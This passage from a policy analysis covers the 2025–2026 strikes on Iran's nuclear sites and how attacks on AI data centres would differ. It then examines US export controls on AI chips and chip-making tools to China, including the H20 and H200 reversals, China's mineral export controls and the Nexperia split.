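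Besides its effect on centrifuge numbers, Stuxnet may have helped persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz. That would have left more time for negotiations, and in November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme temporarily. But Aanonsen cites researchers who think that Stuxnet also led Iran to make offensive cyber forces a priority, and that Iran went on to carry out major operations of its own.

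### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain, and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. Officials soon gave very different estimates of the delay:

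- A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put it at a few months.
- The director of the CIA said that several key facilities would take years to rebuild.
- A Pentagon spokesman said in early July that the programme had fallen back by one to two years.
- The head of the IAEA thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

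Some of these estimates are compatible, because a country can restart a few groups of centrifuges long before it has rebuilt a large plant. The estimates also leave out the uranium that Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and inspectors could not confirm where it was after the strikes. If that stock survived, Iran would need far fewer centrifuges to make material for a bomb than if it started with unenriched uranium.

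The think tank CNAS warned in *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025) that it would take some time to learn whether the strikes had worked, and that they might have brought about what they were meant to prevent. The strategist Matthew Kroenig saw a wider benefit, arguing that leaders elsewhere must now expect a devastating confrontation with the United States if they start an illegal nuclear programme (quoted in The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*). That prospect might well deter a weak country with no programme yet. It is less likely to affect the countries that CNAS worries might seek nuclear weapons, since most of them are American allies and partners.

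War broke out again in February 2026, and Iran's nuclear sites came under attack a second time. A second attack after eight months does not prove that Iran had recovered, because an attacker may return to keep a damaged programme from recovering, as Allied bombers did at the Leuna fuel plant. Repeated attacks give the target more chances to retaliate, and in 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. In her brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer had doubted that repeated strikes could be a lasting solution without a political settlement that gave Iran reasons to stop.

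### How AI projects differ from nuclear programmes

Large AI data centres are easier to find today than many nuclear sites, but that might change after a first attack. Iraq hid its programme after the attack on Osirak, and a government that expected air strikes could put its accelerators in smaller, unmarked or underground buildings. Dispersal would hardly affect the running of finished models, since separate sites can serve separate users, but it would probably hinder large training runs more because their chips have to exchange data constantly. Outsiders would also know less about the sites. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia relied partly on company statements, which the Chinese government could stop.

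How quickly a target could replace destroyed equipment would depend on where the equipment came from. A country that imports all its accelerators is like Iraq in 1981, when France could refuse to supply another reactor. A country that makes its own is more like Iran, which could build new centrifuges. China is between the two, because Huawei designs accelerators but still depends on foreign memory. Advanced chip plants are more like Osirak than data centres are, because only one company makes the lithography machines they need, and it could refuse to replace them.

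Knowledge would survive an attack on AI infrastructure even better than it did in Iraq and Iran, because a country can keep copies of its trained models abroad. Iran could not copy its enriched uranium, so an attacker who found the whole stock could in principle destroy it.

An attack's effect on the target's resolve is harder to predict. Iraq could multiply its nuclear budget because it had been spending so little. A country that already spends heavily on AI has less room to increase its budget, though its government could still divert accelerators from commercial services. An attack would probably have the most effect on a country that had left AI mainly to private companies, because its government might then treat AI as a matter of national survival.

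It is also hard to judge when to attack. Attacks on nuclear programmes caused the most delay when they came early, but Barzashka's argument implies that delay is worth most just before the target succeeds. Inspectors can measure how close a country is to a bomb by its stock of enriched uranium. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a government could easily use up its best chance of surprise years too early, or wait until its rival had copied the model the attack was meant to prevent.

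None of the attacks that delayed a nuclear programme hit a country that already had nuclear weapons. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, before China had the bomb, but held back partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. The Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China had the bomb, and also held back. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, so the attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar offer little guidance on how either would respond to an attack on its data centres.

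## American controls on China's access to AI chips and chip-making tools

The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools since October 2022. This is the longest-running attempt to limit a rival's AI capacity, and it involves no physical destruction. The chip restrictions limit how much computing China can do now, and the tool restrictions limit its ability to make its own chips later. China has far less compute than the United States and cannot yet make up the shortage, but its best AI models are only months behind. The American government has changed its rules several times on which chips can be sold to China, and in 2026 the Chinese government held back chips that the United States was willing to export.

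### How the rules work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some chip-making equipment. The bureau feared that China would use AI for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance.

Exporters needed a licence for any chip that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The second limit was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters most in training. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing this exchange. Its A800 and H800 chips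 moved 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), but they calculated about as fast as the restricted versions.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange limit and began to measure performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the aim was to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, a chip of 800 square millimetres that scores 4,800 has a density of 6. If a designer divides it into three equal chips, each scores only 1,600 but still has a density of 6. All three would need a licence, because the new rule covers any chip that scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92.

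The bureau also restricted a band of weaker chips. Export Compliance Daily gives the limits as a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370 and had a density of about 2.9, so its score was just too low for the first limit and its density just too low for the second. It had fewer processing cores than the H100 but very fast memory, which suited it more to running models than to training them.

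| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | allowed until the October 2023 rule |
| H800 | about 15,800 | allowed until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | about 2,370 | restricted from April 2025, approved in August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | normally refused until January 2026, then judged case by case |

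Factories outside the United States, mainly in Taiwan, make most of these chips. The United States controls their sale through foreign direct product rules, which let it require a licence when products made abroad with American technology, software or tools go to particular countries or companies. It used such a rule in 2020 to stop foreign chipmakers from supplying Huawei, and in 2022 it applied the same kind of rule to advanced chips for the whole of China.

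The rules on tools are stricter for the newest kinds of chip. The 2022 rule required licences for some machines and for Americans who help China develop or produce advanced chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more machines. American officials also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, the other main producers of these tools, to adopt similar controls. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, this should in principle prevent China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre nodes, the industry's names for its newest generations.

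Chinese companies kept buying foreign tools that relied on American technology, so the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls again in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) set one rule for certain advanced tools going anywhere in China and another for a wider range of tools going to named companies. Because almost every chip plant uses at least one American machine, the bureau told exporters to presume that any tool containing a chip falls under the rule for named companies. Japan and the Netherlands are exempt because they can control such exports themselves.

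The same rule closed a serious gap by restricting high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese designers could until then buy abroad for processors made in China. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the bureau takes time to write its rules and often issues temporary licences afterwards, which gives Chinese companies a chance to stockpile.

### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In July the government lifted new restrictions on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. By August it had approved sales of the H20 and a similar chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, in return for 15 per cent of the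 proceeds. Some former officials objected that the government was trading national security for revenue and trade concessions, which it had previously refused to do.

The approval did not restore Nvidia's business in China. Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20, effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China, and in September accused the company of breaking the terms of an antitrust settlement. The Congressional Research Service thinks Beijing may have been pressing for better chips and for technical disclosures.

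In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much larger concession, because the H200's processing score is more than six times the H20's. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seemed to have concluded that selling an older chip could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

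The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must show that the sale won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of those to American customers, buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff as the chips pass through the United States. The bureau kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so a Chinese firm that could get H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou might be refused them for one in Singapore.

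China agreed in January to import several hundred thousand H200s, and in March Nvidia said it had clearance from both governments and was restarting production. By May the United States had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

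Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales from all its licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these products to China and had left them out of its sales guidance. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

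An H200 has the same theoretical computing power as an H100, with more memory, so on Epoch AI's estimates the chips China was holding back in Hong Kong had as much computing power as roughly eight months of Huawei's 2026 output.

American policy could change again. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, when they will no longer be the most advanced. Under a truce that runs to 10 January 2027, the United States is meant to hold off on new technology restrictions while China keeps supplying critical minerals. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* reports that each side has reason to complain, since American officials say the minerals arrive too slowly and Washington has just issued new chip rules.

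### How much compute China has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its worldwide sample of large AI systems and China had about 15 per cent. The sample covers only a minority of the world's systems, and Chinese owners have become more secretive, so the true ratio could be quite different. The paper also counts systems by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

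China's own production would not maintain even that share. Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of accelerators, and its expected output for 2026 is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in H100-equivalents. Foreign chips therefore still matter greatly to China, whether bought legally, smuggled or rented.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. At an assumed black-market price of $40,000 per chip, that would be about 25,000 chips a quarter, or 100,000 a year, which is close to the CNAS median. A trade of that size would help a few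 developers but could not replace legal imports. The number of chips that China kept waiting in Hong Kong in 2026 was more than four times CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2024.

Chinese firms may have obtained some advanced chips without smuggling. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in enforcement that may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries, though Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed. Enforcement is also difficult because an exporter is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, where its goods would end up.

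Renting was even simpler, because a Chinese company could use American chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without any chip crossing China's border. The Biden administration tried to limit this in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

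Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with computing power whose combined processing score exceeds 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters must also get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

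The limit is very low for training, since the leading systems contain more than 100,000 chips. It may matter less for inference, because a company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers and serve different users from each. The exemption for recommendation systems could also be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia's direct sales to China would come to less than $10 billion a year. If Jefferies is even roughly right, data centres abroad had become a much more important source of American compute for Chinese companies than imports, although its estimate may include lost sales to other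 customers in the five countries. Nvidia replied that its total revenue would not change because it had a large backlog of orders. Both could be right, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to other customers.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20 per cent. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win government support or excuse a weak product. The attempts by ten companies to buy H200s against their own government's wishes are better evidence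 of a shortage.

### What the tool controls have done to Chinese production

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces Huawei's AI processors with older deep-ultraviolet machines rather than extreme-ultraviolet ones. The older machines' light is too coarse to print the finest patterns in one exposure, so engineers divide each pattern into several exposures and line them up precisely. This takes longer and gives more chances for error. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers and each exposure succeeds 99 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of chips would work with one exposure per layer, but only about 67 per cent would with four, because all 40 exposures would have to succeed.

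In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's best AI chips, meaning the share that work, had risen to nearly 40 per cent from about 20 per cent a year earlier. Doubling the yield doubles output without any new machines, but even at 40 per cent each working chip takes the silicon and machine time of two and a half. The figures show both how much the controls hampered China and how quickly its engineers were learning.

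Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Production has probably grown, but a more than sevenfold rise in one year would be remarkable, so Kessler's figure was probably too low.

Some of Huawei's past output relied on processors that TSMC had made for an intermediary and on foreign memory that Huawei had bought before the December 2024 rule. The memory will be harder to replace than the processors. CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, is still learning to produce high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei's output could fall sharply once its foreign stockpile runs out. A better yield at SMIC would not help much unless CXMT or another Chinese memory producer caught up as well.

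China has reportedly pressed the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to the Congressional Research Service. This suggests that Beijing does not expect China to make its own supply soon. By contrast, Beijing has held back imports of finished H200 chips.

The tool controls also have gaps. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods, but it names particular companies and subsidiaries, so unlisted firms can buy on their behalf. In September 2025 the United States listed some Chinese firms that it accused of supplying restricted equipment to SMIC. That month the Congressional Research Service reported that CXMT was not on the list and could still buy American tools. It also reported that the list omitted some of the plants where Huawei was thought to make its AI chips. After the 2022 rule, CXMT reportedly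 recalculated the dimensions of its chips so that they fell outside the limits.

Lithography machines are much harder to smuggle than AI chips. The buyer of an extreme-ultraviolet machine needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it, whereas a smuggler can hide a few servers among ordinary freight. This is probably why the ban on these machines has held while restricted chips have kept reaching China.

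### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, using an index that combines the results of many AI capability tests, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to eight months behind closed ones. The two estimates overlap because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, but they measure slightly different gaps. Both may understate the gap if developers tune their models to well-known tests.

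China's average gap of seven months in models looks small for a country with so much less hardware. In the 2025 sample, the United States has five times China's compute, so China is in the same position as a country that has lost four-fifths of its compute in an attack. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, the formula used for such a loss implies that China would be 21 months behind in hardware, three times its gap in models. The difference is only suggestive, because the calculation compares national totals and a country can concentrate its best chips on a few training runs. It still raises the question of how Chinese developers get so much from the chips they have.

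Efficiency partly explains how Chinese developers have progressed despite the controls. A company that is short of chips has a strong reason to reduce the calculations its models need, and it can also save compute by avoiding experiments that others have already shown to fail. Developers can save more through distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures. If distillation is important, China's progress depends partly on American compute, and companies that rely on distillation would have trouble taking the lead.

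Chips bought before the rules tightened also helped. DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until the October 2023 rule. But a stockpile meets a smaller share of a developer's needs as those needs grow. If they grow 2.5-fold each year, chips that met all of them in late 2023 would meet only about 6 per cent in late 2026. Stockpiles can therefore explain a small gap in 2024 much better than one in 2026. If the gap stays small for several more years, the reasons must be smuggled and rented chips, Chinese chips and better methods.

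Test scores also don't measure how much a country can use its models. A developer may need only a modest share of its compute to train a model that does well on tests, but serving hundreds of millions of people or running thousands of automated researchers takes far more. This was Lin's complaint. Two countries with equally good models could differ greatly in how much work those models do, and the controls could have their greatest effect on that difference.

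Nobody knows how Chinese developers would have fared without the controls. They might have drawn level, or they might still have trailed by seven months because American companies had more money and experience. There is hardly any earlier record to compare, because the United States introduced the controls seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The short gap shows that the controls have not kept China far behind the frontier, as some supporters hoped they would, but it does not show whether they slowed China down.

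### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics say China's chip industry lacked customers above all, and that the controls have provided them. Before 2022, Chinese officials wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, but the companies preferred foreign ones because they were better. Once Washington could cut off supplies at any time, a Chinese supplier became worth having even if its products were worse. Its early customers then gave it revenue and showed it what to fix. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Whitney, 2024) argues that the controls have in this way accelerated and expanded Chinese efforts to design products without American technology.

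A commenter told the US Bureau of Industry and Security that the 2022 rule had greatly helped Chinese suppliers of chip-making materials. The bureau replied that the restrictions might give those suppliers a chance to fill gaps in the market, and said it had tried to restrict only goods that China needed and could not make. That principle is sensible, but there are fewer such goods as Chinese suppliers improve, and a restriction can itself lead them to improve.

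The Chinese government's funding for the chip industry exceeds $150 billion, according to Legis1, though that figure is for older kinds of chip and does not measure how much the controls increased funding. Officials also considered letting companies import H200s only if they bought Chinese accelerators too. This would use the shortage of foreign chips to guarantee orders for domestic ones.

In July 2025, soon after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden ways to track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied this, and nobody has published evidence that it did. But American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should report their location, so the suspicion had some basis. The 2026 rules then required every H200 bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, and Engadget reports that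 this made Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities. Stuxnet gave governments reason to be careful with equipment that a rival has handled. The security claim may also be partly an excuse to favour Huawei, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

American companies have lost business because of the controls. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares American suppliers of Chinese firms that faced export controls with similar companies. The affected suppliers cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and did not replace them with new customers elsewhere. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value. Their profits and employment fell, as did bank lending to them. The study covers export controls in general, not only those on AI. Some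 of the lost business went to toolmakers in third countries, which used the American controls to win Chinese customers, according to the Republic of Agora (2024), which also recommends that Washington avoid further restrictions that its allies do not share.

Nvidia's experience is less clear. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so losing it was serious. But by March 2026 Nvidia's sales were growing at 73 per cent a year with almost no revenue from China, because other customers wanted every chip it could make. While demand exceeds supply, refusing a Chinese order costs Nvidia little. Toolmakers risk more by losing Chinese orders, since a plant that learns to use a competitor's machines may never switch back.

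Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. It announced a plan in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the industry by 2030, and the Congressional Research Service describes its Made in China 2025 programme as an attempt to dominate advanced industries partly by acquiring foreign technology. American companies that sold freely to China before 2018 helped its chipmakers develop. They argue that selling more now would supply what China lacks until Chinese companies can replace the American ones, rather than keep China dependent. McGuire (2025), who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told Congress that controls on chips and chip-making equipment were among the most powerful tools the United States had in its competition with China.

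The early plans show that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency before 2022. The controls could also have given Chinese companies a commercial reason to want it, as Whitney argues, but the size of that added effect is hard to measure because China's chip spending was already rising.

The H200 episode is the closest thing to a test of whether American restrictions were the main cause of China's drive for self-sufficiency. If they were, relaxing them should have weakened the drive, but Beijing restricted imports and told companies to use domestic chips. Critics of the restrictions can answer that the relaxation came too late, because by 2025 no Chinese official would again trust a supply that Washington had cut off and restored within four months. The episode therefore can't settle what caused the drive, but it is evidence against the hope among American officials that selling an older chip would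 slow it.

The defenders' better argument is that guaranteed orders will not help Huawei make many more accelerators in the next year or two. Huawei needs memory that China cannot yet make in quantity and that foreign companies are not allowed to sell it. The orders can still pay for research, new plants and the years of practice that raise yields. Chip controls are therefore most likely to backfire if the tool and memory controls fail, because a Chinese supplier could then serve the customers that Nvidia lost.

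## China's controls on minerals and the Nexperia dispute

The United States could restrict China's chip supply because American and allied companies dominate several steps in making chips, but China dominates others. It refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths and is the leading producer of germanium. It has restricted exports of these materials in stages since 2023. In 2025 it also blocked exports of simple car chips after the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. These measures helped China win concessions within months. There is little sign that they slowed American AI, and they gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

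### Why hubs give governments power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a few governments came to hold this kind of power. It treats the world economy as a network of nodes, such as banks and suppliers, joined by ties. New nodes tend to connect to those that already have many ties, because they are cheaper or more useful to deal with, so a few hubs end up handling much of the traffic. Companies create these hubs to save money, and governments later discover that they can use them to gain power.

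A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies have done both with SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. To use a hub in these ways, a government also needs suitable laws and agencies. On the internet, the United States could make its companies hand over information but had no institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off.

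Using a hub in this way encourages others to leave it. Farrell and Newman expect targeted states to isolate themselves, retaliate through their own hubs or build new networks once the harm from staying outweighs the benefit. Suppose a buyer saves $10 million a year by using a dominant supplier and would lose $500 million if that supplier cut it off. The buyer should stay only while it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 2 per cent. Each new embargo raises that estimate, even for buyers it did not target. Farrell and Newman think American power would suffer most if allies left, because allies are most able to set up alternatives.

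Their theory only partly fits minerals. It excludes markets with many suppliers, such as oil, but could cover gallium, which has practically one. However, a bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a chipmaker gains little besides a lower price when other chipmakers buy Chinese gallium. A new refinery can therefore win customers one at a time, and buyers who are willing to pay more and wait should find China's control of minerals easier to escape than SWIFT.

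### From licences to bans

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, ten months after the first American chip rules. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its reviews of graphite exports there. Observers widely saw this as retaliation for new American chip restrictions, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

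In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences for seven rare earths. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that are not especially scarce but are hard to process. Estimates of China's share of refining range from about 70 per cent, in Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA na disputa* (2026), to more than 90 per cent, in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

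In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls, along with some processing equipment and battery materials. For the first time it also claimed control over goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift notes that the United States had long used the same method for chips. China had refined these metals for decades, so between 2023 and 2025 it mainly gained the legal means to withhold them.

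| Material | Use in AI infrastructure | Chinese restriction, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power converters, lasers for optical links | Licence; ban on sales to the US suspended |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, some communication chips | Licence; ban on sales to the US suspended |
| Antimony | Flame retardants, lead-acid backup batteries | Licence; ban on sales to the US suspended |
| Graphite | Lithium-ion backup batteries | Licence; stricter reviews for the US suspended |
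| Dysprosium, terbium | Heat-resistant magnets for motors | Licence |
| Erbium and four other rare earths | Erbium amplifies signals in long optical cables | Suspended |

AI processors are mostly silicon, so a gallium shortage would first affect the power supplies and optical links around them. Designers can use silicon instead in many power converters, with some loss of efficiency, but gallium would be much harder to replace in lasers.

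### What the restrictions achieved

China's export ban on gallium and germanium seems to have done little damage. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on both would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Nvidia took a larger accounting charge when the American government restricted its H20 chip, though such a charge is not directly comparable to a loss of national output. The ban was in force for most of 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled. It might have done more damage if it had lasted until buyers used up their stockpiles.

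The ban also applied to a single country, which made it easy to evade. American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply in the following months, which suggests that traders were rerouting Chinese material through those countries. The rare-earth licences of April 2025 covered every destination, so a buyer could not avoid them simply by ordering through a third country.

That difference may help explain why the rare-earth controls had more effect. They threatened to shut down the American car industry and complicate military production, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing interdependence*. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) that the controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war. In July 2025, for example, Washington decided to lift restrictions on chip-design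 software in return for rare-earth magnets.

The two governments made a wider deal after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in late October. China suspended its October controls for a year, along with the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also agreed to issue general licences for these materials and for graphite to American users and their suppliers. Exame reports that Washington held back several tariffs in return, including an extra 100 per cent tariff due to begin in November 2025.

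Dropping the threatened tariff was a weak concession, because Trump had made the threat only after China announced the October controls. Washington gave up more by suspending a recent rule that extended its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations to companies at least half owned by those on it. China had thus used its mineral controls to loosen US controls on chip-making tools, since the rule would have closed one of the main gaps in them.

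Throughout the truce, the United States kept its most important controls, those on high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip-making tools. It issued its rule on remote access to AI chips days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures.

### The suspensions run out

China extended both suspensions by two months shortly before they expired. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027. On 24 November it extended the pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that the second extension ran until roughly the end of the tariff deal and did not dismantle China's system of export controls.

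Much of that system still operates. Exporters need licences for gallium, germanium and the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025. China also still forbids sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher told the state-owned newspaper that the extension showed goodwill.

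It also preserves the threat. A day after the second extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods, and China could respond simply by letting the suspensions lapse. But Farrell and Newman's argument implies that buyers who can't be sure of supplies for more than two months at a time have good reason to pay for alternatives.

### Nexperia

Nexperia is a European company that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester process silicon wafers, and other plants cut up the wafers and package the chips. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, bought Nexperia in 2019. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business told Yicai Global that about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control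 Dispute*). China could therefore stop most of the company's deliveries by blocking exports from that plant.

In September 2025 the Dutch government ordered Nexperia and its 30 entities around the world not to change their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. It feared that Europe would lose important technical knowledge, and said the company's management had serious failings. According to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*, Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, had a conflict of interest and had tried to dismiss three board members. A Dutch court then stripped Wingtech of control.

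China retaliated by banning exports of the chips packaged in Dongguan, and carmakers ran short of them. The shortage eased after both governments reversed their decisions, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the court's measures remained. China's export ban had put pressure on Dutch ministers, but they could not tell judges to reinstate Wingtech.

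Nexperia has in effect become two companies. The Chinese side can't get wafers from Hamburg or Manchester, so it is building its own wafer supply, and the Dutch side is building its own packaging capacity because it can't use the plants in China.

The Chinese side began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and reached trial production with Chinese manufacturers in July and August 2026. It expects its three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. Its new wafers are 12 inches across instead of eight. Its manager says they yield 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips, which is plausible because they have 2.25 times the area. The company has also cut some prices. The manager has an interest in sounding confident, and trial production may not lead quickly to full output. Still, simple chips have proved much easier to replace than the high-bandwidth memory that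 Huawei needs.

The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). If both sides finish replacing what they got from each other, China's export block and any Dutch attempt to withhold wafers will lose most of their effect. Customers will have two separate suppliers, though they may pay more to cover the duplicated capacity.

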